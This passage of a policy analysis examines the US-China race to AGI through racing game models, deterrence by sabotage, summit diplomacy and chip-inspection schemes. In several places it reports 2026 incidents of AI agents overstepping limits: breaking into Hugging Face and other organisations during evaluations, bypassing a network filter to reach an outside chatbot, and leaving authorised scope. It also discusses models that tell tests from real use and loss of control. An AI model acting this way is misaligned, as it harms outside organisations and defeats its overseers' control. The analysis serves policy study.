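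The June order shows that Washington can stop a company from selling a model, but not that it could direct a company to build AGI. Giving such direction may not require full nationalisation. In 1942 the American government halted civilian car production and directed the manufacturers into war work, but left them privately owned. A similar arrangement for AI would be easier than a takeover, though it would still depend on the engineers' cooperation. For now, an analyst should treat companies as the competitors in the race to AGI, which states are able to interrupt. This is less true of China, whose government has been more willing to tell private laboratories what to work on.

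### What middle powers could do

Writers on AI policy use the term "middle powers" for countries such as Britain, France, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea, which have some strengths in AI but cannot match the United States or China. Proposals for these countries range from allying with Washington to building a frontier model together.

Allying with the United States is the cheapest option for other countries. Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes an American export programme that would link partner countries' leading AI companies to American technology and help with finance. An ally would get better models than it could build itself, but would depend on the United States for them. Washington could exploit that dependence or forget about it. ECFR says the United States has already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. Leicht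 argues that the June order was worse in one respect, because officials were pursuing a domestic cyber security aim and did not seriously consider its effect on allies.

American companies sell "sovereign" AI services to customers worried about this. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI can give a country more control over its data and computing, but often just change how it depends on foreign companies. Storing data in Frankfurt protects it from some dangers, but does not help if the American government orders the supplier to switch off the model.

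Britain has tried to be a useful ally as well as a loyal one. Its AI Security Institute has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that the institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos attracted interest from other countries. Testing gives Britain early knowledge of dangerous abilities and some influence over how others measure them. But the institute relies on developers for access to unreleased models and cannot stop their release.

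A joint project would give its members a model of their own. ECFR proposes that the EU start a club with Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea to share the costs. Money is probably not the main obstacle. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 2 million chips and 9 gigawatts of power, and that its hardware would cost $200 billion. The hardware cost is about 0.5% of the proposed members' combined annual output, though they would also have to pay for power and staff and replace the machine every few years.

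Engineers and time are harder to find. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* says the United States and China have nearly 70% of top AI researchers. It offers Airbus as a model for European-style cooperation, but Airbus began in 1970 and took about three decades to match Boeing. A project that slow would come too late if AGI arrived in the 2030s. The member countries would also have to agree on a site, a budget and who may use the AI model, and they would probably still need Nvidia's chips.

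Supporters of a joint project disagree about what it should build. ECFR would invest partly in new approaches, such as AI for robots, because current methods may soon reach their limits. Leicht replies that a country seeking real independence must compete using proven methods, and calls anything less "sovereignty theatre". His argument follows if frontier models are decisive and access to American models is unreliable. He acknowledges that both premises are open to dispute, and still regards secure access deals with the United States as the best option where they can work. If a six-month-old model is good enough for most purposes, a joint frontier project would be a very expensive way to protect against losing access to American models.

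Countries could instead apply pressure together. Hindustan Times suggests that India, France and Japan threaten to switch to open-weight models or alternative chip designs if Washington restricts their access. The threat has some force because American companies want those markets, but many of the best open models are Chinese, so carrying it out might replace dependence on the United States with dependence on China. A supplier group that included the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could make a much stronger threat. But its members rely on American protection to very different degrees, and those that rely on it most would have a strong reason to make a separate deal.

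Existing coalitions show how hard it is to keep a common position. In autumn 2026, 20 countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Britain stayed out, while Norway and Finland led the group and Australia, Singapore and the UAE joined it. These five signatories also belong to Pax Silica, whose American sponsor had said in June that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Most middle powers are evidently trying to keep Washington's favour while asking it to be more careful.

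*Programmable Sovereignty* proposes a compromise in which countries pool enough computing to make their dependence reversible, without trying to match the leaders at every stage. A shared reserve of 240,000 chips, enough to run the 10,000 copies of Kimi K3 in the earlier example, would cost far less than a frontier laboratory and would keep hospitals and ministries running if a supplier cut them off. It would not protect the countries against a rival with much better AI, and it would be only as good as the latest model someone had chosen to publish.

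## Testing plans to win first or to deter

A government that expects AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage has two plans that don't need a rival's consent. It can sprint, putting speed ahead of other goals to build AGI first, or it can threaten to wreck the project of any rival that sprints. Withholding chips from rivals helps with either plan but is not enough on its own. Whether either plan works depends on how the other side responds.

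### How a race uses up safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

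A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. The team doesn't care which team succeeds when e is 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the second team lets the leader win with safety s, it can expect s(1 − e). To win instead, it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also roughly what it can expect to gain. It will therefore cut corners if

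s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can raise its safety level only to Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, because any extra precaution would tempt the second team to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, it can reach a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. At half enmity it can reach 0.4, and the chance falls to 60%. Halving the enmity lowers the risk as much as doubling the lead would.

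Surprisingly, the race can become more dangerous when the teams know more. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1:

| What each team knows | Full enmity | Half enmity |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

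Ignorance is always safest in this model, because a team that knows nothing has to choose one level of safety for every situation and can't drop its precautions when the race is close. But at half enmity, full openness is safer than letting each team know only its own position, so the result doesn't support secrecy between rivals in general.

The model greatly simplifies the race by assuming that the teams choose once and can't react to each other, that they all feel the same enmity, and that each knows exactly how much danger it is accepting. It also measures capability and safety on the same abstract scale, so nobody can put China's lag of six or seven months into the formula.

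There is some evidence that a competitor who is behind poses a real danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The players were not running a laboratory, but their attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices.

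### When rivals slow down instead

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Once either firm's AI gets ahead of that research, both face a risk λ of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

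If the risk λ is constant, the firms race when λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), and racing flat out is no longer an equilibrium when λ is above (1 − g)α. Between those values, they may either race or slow to the pace of safety research. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, each firm's payoff is 0.40 if both slow down and 0.34 if both race. But if one firm is determined to race, the other does worse by slowing down than by racing too.

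Hidden progress makes restraint harder in this model because a side that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival finds out. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion because the teams in their model couldn't respond to what they learned. Openness is therefore more useful when rivals have time to react.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the effect of competing to be first from the effects of impatience and of the risk that a developer imposes on others. Even a company with no competitors could move too fast for everyone else's safety.

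### What close rivals did in 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had also breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

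Both companies then slowed some of their work. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause tool use and all other training and evaluation for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed American government sites. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the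 October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI's rivals were close enough to benefit from the pauses. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 on 30 September. In the simple racing model, a company with almost no lead over a hostile rival takes almost no precautions. The pauses are therefore evidence against applying that model to American companies with enmity near 1, the value at which a company considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. OpenAI presumably prefers a success at Anthropic to a disaster.

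The pauses also sacrificed fairly little progress. At the usual American pace on Epoch AI's index, even a complete two-week halt would mean losing only about half a point. And the companies had their own reasons to act, since their agents had broken into organisations that could sue them or complain to the authorities.

Other events that year fit the racing model better. In February Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. That is close to the rule that a company can be only as safe as its lead allows. The faulty evaluations had also gone on for months before anyone stopped them. A government that feared domination by a rival would feel much greater enmity than these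 companies do, and might have to give up far more than a few weeks.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept two of the racers' assumptions and argue that they make racing self-defeating. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Three dangers follow:

- **War.** A project that could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent gives the rival a reason to attack before it is finished. If spies can steal the work, the rival keeps up. If they can't, the rival has more reason to attack.
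- **Loss of control.** A decisive lead requires AI to improve extremely fast, which leaves the least time to work out how to control it.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of a system that could defeat any army could also use it against their own country's courts, legislature and voters.

A country sprinting to build superintelligence could avoid the danger of war in three ways, but each has a problem. Its rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the rival wouldn't be racing. The country might hide its project, though a programme that large would be hard to conceal. Or the rival might hold off from attacking because it expected to win, in which case the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

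The trap applies only to people who expect AI to give the winner a decisive advantage. Someone who expects a useful but temporary lead can reject the first assumption, but then has much less reason to sprint.

Katzke and Futerman add that states are in a trust dilemma, where each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, its expected payoff is 10q from holding back and 1 + q from racing. Holding back is therefore better if q is above 1/9, or about 11%.

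That low figure depends on the small reward for racing alone. If the lone racer got 9 instead of 2, the required confidence would rise to 50%, and at 10 no level of confidence would be enough. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) represent the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone racer gets 4, while each country gets 3 if both hold back. Supporters and opponents of racing therefore disagree mainly about whether winning alone would be better than mutual restraint, after accounting for the risks of war and lost control.

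Even Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which a state would race. In it, the United States is about to finish building a superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States stops, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction. Building is then the smaller risk. Stopping would be the better choice if an agreement cut the 20% to 5%, or if the United States considered Chinese dominance less than roughly half as bad as extinction.

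### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

The first danger Rendall and colleagues list, before war and loss of control, is that a country racing to build AGI could lose. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. An American crash programme that provoked a Chinese one could leave the United States with a smaller lead and worse precautions than before.

In their account, war could start without anyone planning an attack. A state that was falling behind might hand nuclear launch decisions to AI so that it could react faster, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating them. Secret cyberattacks could also mislead both sides in a crisis. A government might refuse to back down because it did not know that an enemy had already penetrated its systems and that its forces would not work.

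The third danger is that nobody controls the resulting AI. Developers reward an AI for its behavior without knowing what causes it, so a model that behaves well in training may be pursuing a goal they didn't intend. Testing may not reveal this, because frontier models can often distinguish tests from real use. According to Rendall and colleagues, 40% of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

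Competition increases this danger because the least careful project can decide the outcome for everyone. If five projects each had an independent 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Officials who fear losing may also accept such odds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote.

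### The reply that restraint helps a dictatorship

People who favour racing answer that if a democracy slows down, a dictatorship may win. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, have both argued that democracies need to develop AGI before authoritarian states do. The fear is reasonable, because a government that already censors its citizens could use superintelligence to watch all of them, and a regime that no longer needed human soldiers or officials would be very hard to remove.

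Aschenbrenner adds that a healthy lead gives the leader time to spend on safety. The model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him, because a larger lead allows more safety. But a sprint is likely to raise enmity too. If it doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 while raising enmity from 0.5 to 1, the level of safety the leader could maintain would stay at 0.4.

The leader would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, which has promised dominance but shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intend. They also point out that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China refrains from attacking first and then gives in without unacceptable losses.

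Another argument for speed is that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slower AI progress would also slow safety research. This is a good reason to keep building better models, but it doesn't require building them as fast as possible, because a company can spend more time studying each model before training the next.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race. China's leaders do not appear to be racing for AGI, so for now the fear of a dictatorship is a better argument for keeping the American lead and watching China closely than for starting to race.

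### Deterring a sprint with sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose instead that rivals deter one another, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state threatens to disable a dangerous AI project before it succeeds.

The threat has several levels. A state begins with espionage to find out what its rival is doing. If the rival's project looks dangerous, the state can use cyberattacks to spoil a training run or shut down a data centre. As a last resort, it can bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that states should discuss these steps in advance, so that each knows what the other would treat as a threat to its survival.

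Critics of the plan include David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr; and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney. They mostly question whether a state could detect a sprint, stop it, and make clear what would trigger an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research with no human involvement. A recursion may be hard for rivals to detect, because a company could start one in an existing data centre. Abecassis warns that it might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years, according to most projections.

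Even a few weeks may be too little time. OpenAI took until 20 July 2026 to find that its own agents had probably carried out the Hugging Face attack, which had ended a week earlier. A foreign spy agency would have less information. MAIM also conflicts with efforts to stop theft. Hendrycks and Khoja count the lax security of AI laboratories as something that makes deterrence possible, but it also lets spies steal from those laboratories.

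Frontier AI projects are hard to protect from attack because training depends on expensive chips in large, hot buildings that companies can't easily put underground. Blocking the supply of new chips could delay a project for months or years. Rehman and his colleagues object that these threats may not deter anyone, because a country would lose its programme whether it halted or was attacked, so it might as well continue.

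Their point is easy to put in numbers. Let V be the value of success, p the chance that sabotage stops the project, and K whatever the attack costs beyond the project itself. A sprint is still worthwhile if

(1 − p)V > pK.

Suppose winning is worth V = 100 and sabotage has a probability p = 80% of stopping the sprint. Sabotage then deters the sprint only if K, the loss from being stopped, is above 25. If K is zero, any chance of success makes the sprint worth trying. Raising p to 95% lowers the necessary K to about 5, so a threat to destroy only the project, which keeps K small, has to be almost certain to work.

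Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help even if it fails to deter. A country determined to race ahead would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They compare the plan to American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. But China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that victims could reliably tell who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, because sabotage stops a project no matter who carries it out. But blaming the wrong country could lead to war. If Russia secretly wrecked an American training run, for example, Washington might blame China.

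An intelligence recursion would be hard to set as a clear limit because companies are approaching it gradually, as METR's review of Anthropic suggests. A rival government would have to decide, without METR's access, whether research done mostly, but not entirely, by AI had gone too far.

Hendrycks and Khoja think some vagueness about what would trigger retaliation is useful. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid failed, while AI could take over research without any public sign. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves reject "AGI" as a trigger because it is too vague.

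### Whether a state would really attack

Bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres would be extremely risky. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war over what looks like harmless computing, and cite Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's RAND working paper on preventive attack. They also think officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make war less likely but also make the threat behind MAIM less believable.

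This could change if a government saw clear signs of an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that fell behind regularly went to war with the leader, though players in a game risk nothing by attacking. A state might also wrongly expect a limited strike to stay limited.

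Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They are right that states would have reasons to sabotage each other even without MAIM, and discussing limits in advance could prevent some mistakes. But a public promise to attack also pressures a government to act on a false alarm.

The lower levels of the threat are the most believable, since intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology companies and prepare cyberattacks against them. Such operations could delay a sprint and warn the sprinter, but probably could not stop a well-protected project for long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that deterrence would become unstable if missiles were the only threat left. Better computer security could cause this by blocking spies and hackers while leaving the buildings exposed to missiles.

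## Testing whether the race can be limited by agreement

A government can race to build AGI, or threaten to sabotage a rival's project, without the rival's consent. Limiting the race by agreement requires that consent and four other conditions. Each side must lose more when the other does what the agreement prohibits than it gains by doing the same. The limit must be definite enough for both sides to recognise a breach. Each side must be able to discover a breach in time to act, and must have a response that makes cheating not worth the risk.

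A joint promise to develop AI responsibly might suit both governments, but it would be too vague for anyone to tell when one of them had broken it. A promise not to train any model with more than 10^27 operations is specific, but each government would still have to find out how many operations the other was using.

### The three summits of 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May led to an agreement to talk about AI. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but not AI. A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump confirmed on 21 May that he had discussed safeguards with Xi.

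Claude Mythos had given both sides a reason to talk. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society explains that Beijing first suspected American hype or an excuse to keep China out, then worried that American companies could keep powerful cyber tools to themselves while Chinese networks stayed exposed. She thinks this gives China a real incentive to support rules on misuse, escalation and crisis communication.

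Hours before he met Xi in Washington on 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" Xi replied from the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, 2026). The two governments nevertheless agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) also lists both items, which makes them the firmest AI commitments of the year.

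The governments disagreed about what to call the dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced a "U.S.-China AI Dialogue" that Monday. By the weekend the White House was calling it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and claiming that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", but China's list kept "AI". Officials can hold talks without agreeing on a name, but a treaty would need a shared definition. Because Trump's term covers AI in general, an "SI incident" could be anything from a faulty spam filter to an escaped AI agent.

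On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier suggested that they discuss uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November lasted about an hour and came three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails", though the phrase looks like a translation back into English and may not be his exact wording. In the same account, he admitted that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of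 military SI* reports that he also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" at the surrounding Asia-Pacific summit. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Any early agreement is therefore likely to be between the two countries alone.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. As of late November, the reported agenda was tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027, and neither government had announced a new AI agreement for the meeting.

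### What an incident channel could do

If escaped American AI agents attacked a Chinese bank, a quick message from Washington might stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack by the American government. But Washington would have to know what had happened, and OpenAI took about a week to suspect its own agents of the Hugging Face break-in. For such messages to be useful, governments would therefore have to share suspicions as well as findings, and they may be reluctant to do so when the suspicions are about their own companies.

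A hotline also works only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that the value of an AI hotline would depend on who staffed it and how much each government prioritised it. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

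### Human control of weapons

The White House said that in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that China's official summary made the same point. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing a much broader understanding between Trump and Xi, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".

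The evidence for the broader promise is weaker. VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's account, in which Xi calls for AI in general to remain under human control. Bessent described the promise once as covering "any" military decision and once as covering only "major" operations. Using a drone that selects its own target might break the first version but not the second.

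"Involved" is also a low standard, since it could describe an officer with ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

Neither promise comes with inspections or a penalty, and inspections would be very hard to arrange. An inspector would have to read the software in the other side's command systems, and its owners could change it the next day. The nuclear promise is still fairly believable because neither leader has much reason to let a machine start a nuclear war. The broader promise would be harder to keep because armies want AI partly so that they can act faster than the enemy, and Liao says China's army is seeking this advantage.

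| Commitment | In both governments' texts? | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | Yes | How far AI may shape the warnings and advice leaders receive |
| AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Yes | What counts as an incident |
| Humans involved in military decisions (November 2026) | No | "Major" and "involved" |
| Guardrails for AI in general (November 2026) | No | Which guardrails, and for which systems |

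### Proposals to slow development

AI companies and their staff have proposed ways to slow down, some of which would not require a treaty. Employees wrote a letter in July titled "Pacing the Frontier", and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators whatever others did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

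Only the last of Amodei's steps needs China's consent. Evaluators could start work now, but they would mainly find dangers, and development would slow only if companies acted on the findings. American companies could also coordinate their pace without China, if competition law allowed it, but this would shorten their lead. If they worked at half speed while Chinese companies continued as before, a lead of six and a half months would last 13 months, and a three-month slowdown would shorten it by about a month and a half. The lead would shrink less if Chinese progress depends on copying American models, because there would be less to copy.

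The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not require China's participation either. Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. These measures might help companies catch mistakes, but none of them limits how fast the companies develop AI.

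Congress could impose limits by law. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Trump, whose party had just lost the midterm elections, told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails", but said he would not accept rules that left the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He also claimed, wrongly, that China has no guardrails, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. Baidu, for example, had to wait a long time for permission to release its chatbot. But China's rules control what models tell users more than how fast companies build them, so they offer little reassurance to Americans worried about the race.

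The most ambitious proposal does need China's cooperation. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that governments should build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments would then use it to halt frontier AI development until researchers could show that it was safe to continue, which might take decades. Someone who opposes a halt could still support building the switch now, since governments could decide later whether to use it.

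Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rate a halt as the safest of four strategies. They concede that it would be hard to implement and would delay AI's benefits, and they see a moderate risk that it would lock in a bad political order. These ratings are their own judgements and depend heavily on their belief that superintelligence built soon would probably escape control.

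### What inspectors could check

AI chips are the easiest thing to count, because very few factories make the best ones. Governments could register each chip at the factory, record where its owner installed it, and send inspectors to check a random sample. If the owner has secretly moved a fraction f of its registered chips, the chance that a sample of n chips misses all of them is

(1 − f)^n

Suppose a country registers a million chips and moves 20,000 of them, or 2%, to a secret site. Inspectors who checked 150 registered chips at random would have about a 5% chance (0.98^150) of missing all the moved ones, provided nobody can forge a chip's identity.

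But checking a sample of registered chips can't reveal unregistered ones. Smugglers may already have brought China enough chips for a frontier training run, if someone could gather them in one place. Estimates of the number smuggled vary so widely that inspectors would not know how many chips to look for. Inspectors would also need access to Huawei's suppliers, since Chinese factories could make unregistered chips too.

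Large data centres are visible to satellites, so a government could require the other side to declare every site above, say, 100 megawatts. That much power would run about 48,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, and about 120,000 at that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The same power limit would therefore allow the country with the better chips two and a half times as much computing, and China would surely object. A limit on computing would be fairer but harder to check by satellite.

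Developers could also stay under a power limit by dividing the work among ten smaller sites, though training across distant sites is slower and harder. Satellite images can't show whether a building is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

To learn that, inspectors would need evidence from the machines. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. This short code changes if the weights change but does not reveal them. The developer would keep a log of the data and settings it used in training. Inspectors would later choose some fingerprints, ask which training run produced them, and repeat short stretches of that run on computers both sides trusted. If the log were false, the results should not match.

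Even this method would miss unregistered chips, and both governments would have to trust that the recording software had no back door. The method would also miss progress that needs less computing. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a limit set at one tenth of today's requirement would stop preventing that ability after about two years. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more ordinary businesses.

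Inspections must also be frequent. If a forbidden run takes three months and each monthly inspection has a 40% chance of detecting it, inspectors would catch it 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). With a single inspection at the end, they might find the run only after the developer had copied the finished model elsewhere.

### Whether rivals could trust a limit

Sceptics think an agreement would fail because software progress is too easy to hide. A researcher can send a better training method by email, and AI agents doing research in a data centre look from outside much like AI agents serving customers. Hidden progress would be most valuable when AI was speeding up research, which is also when a limit would matter most.

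Cheating would also affect the two countries differently. If both agreed to stop but China secretly continued at its usual pace for three months, its lag would fall from six or seven months to three or four. America would still be ahead when it resumed, so its lead gives it some room to take the risk. China would have no such margin if America cheated. Even if neither cheated, a freeze would keep China in second place, so Beijing would probably want something in return, most obviously access to advanced chips, which Washington is trying to restrict. Bessent, the official most closely involved in the dialogue, told CNBC after Shenzhen that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

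Supporters of an agreement can answer that bitter rivals have reached narrower agreements before. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. That summer they also agreed with Britain to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could usually detect them. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count.

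Those successes also show the limits of arms control. Both powers moved their nuclear tests underground. After freezing launchers, they fitted more warheads to each missile, much as an AI company might get more from a fixed number of chips. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union expanded a secret weapons programme after signing it. AI software resembles a biological laboratory more than a missile silo, because it can serve peaceful or dangerous purposes and little of the difference is visible from outside.

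Trump does not oppose every limit on powerful technology. In September he pressed for nuclear arms control talks with Russia and China, according to Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). For AI, a step comparable to the test ban would be for each government to notify the other before any training run above an agreed size at a declared site. Each government could use chip records and satellites to check part of the other's compliance, and a breach would give early warning. The agreement would not cover research or smaller runs, so it could not stop an intelligence explosion, but it would give the two governments something specific to negotiate in their new dialogue.
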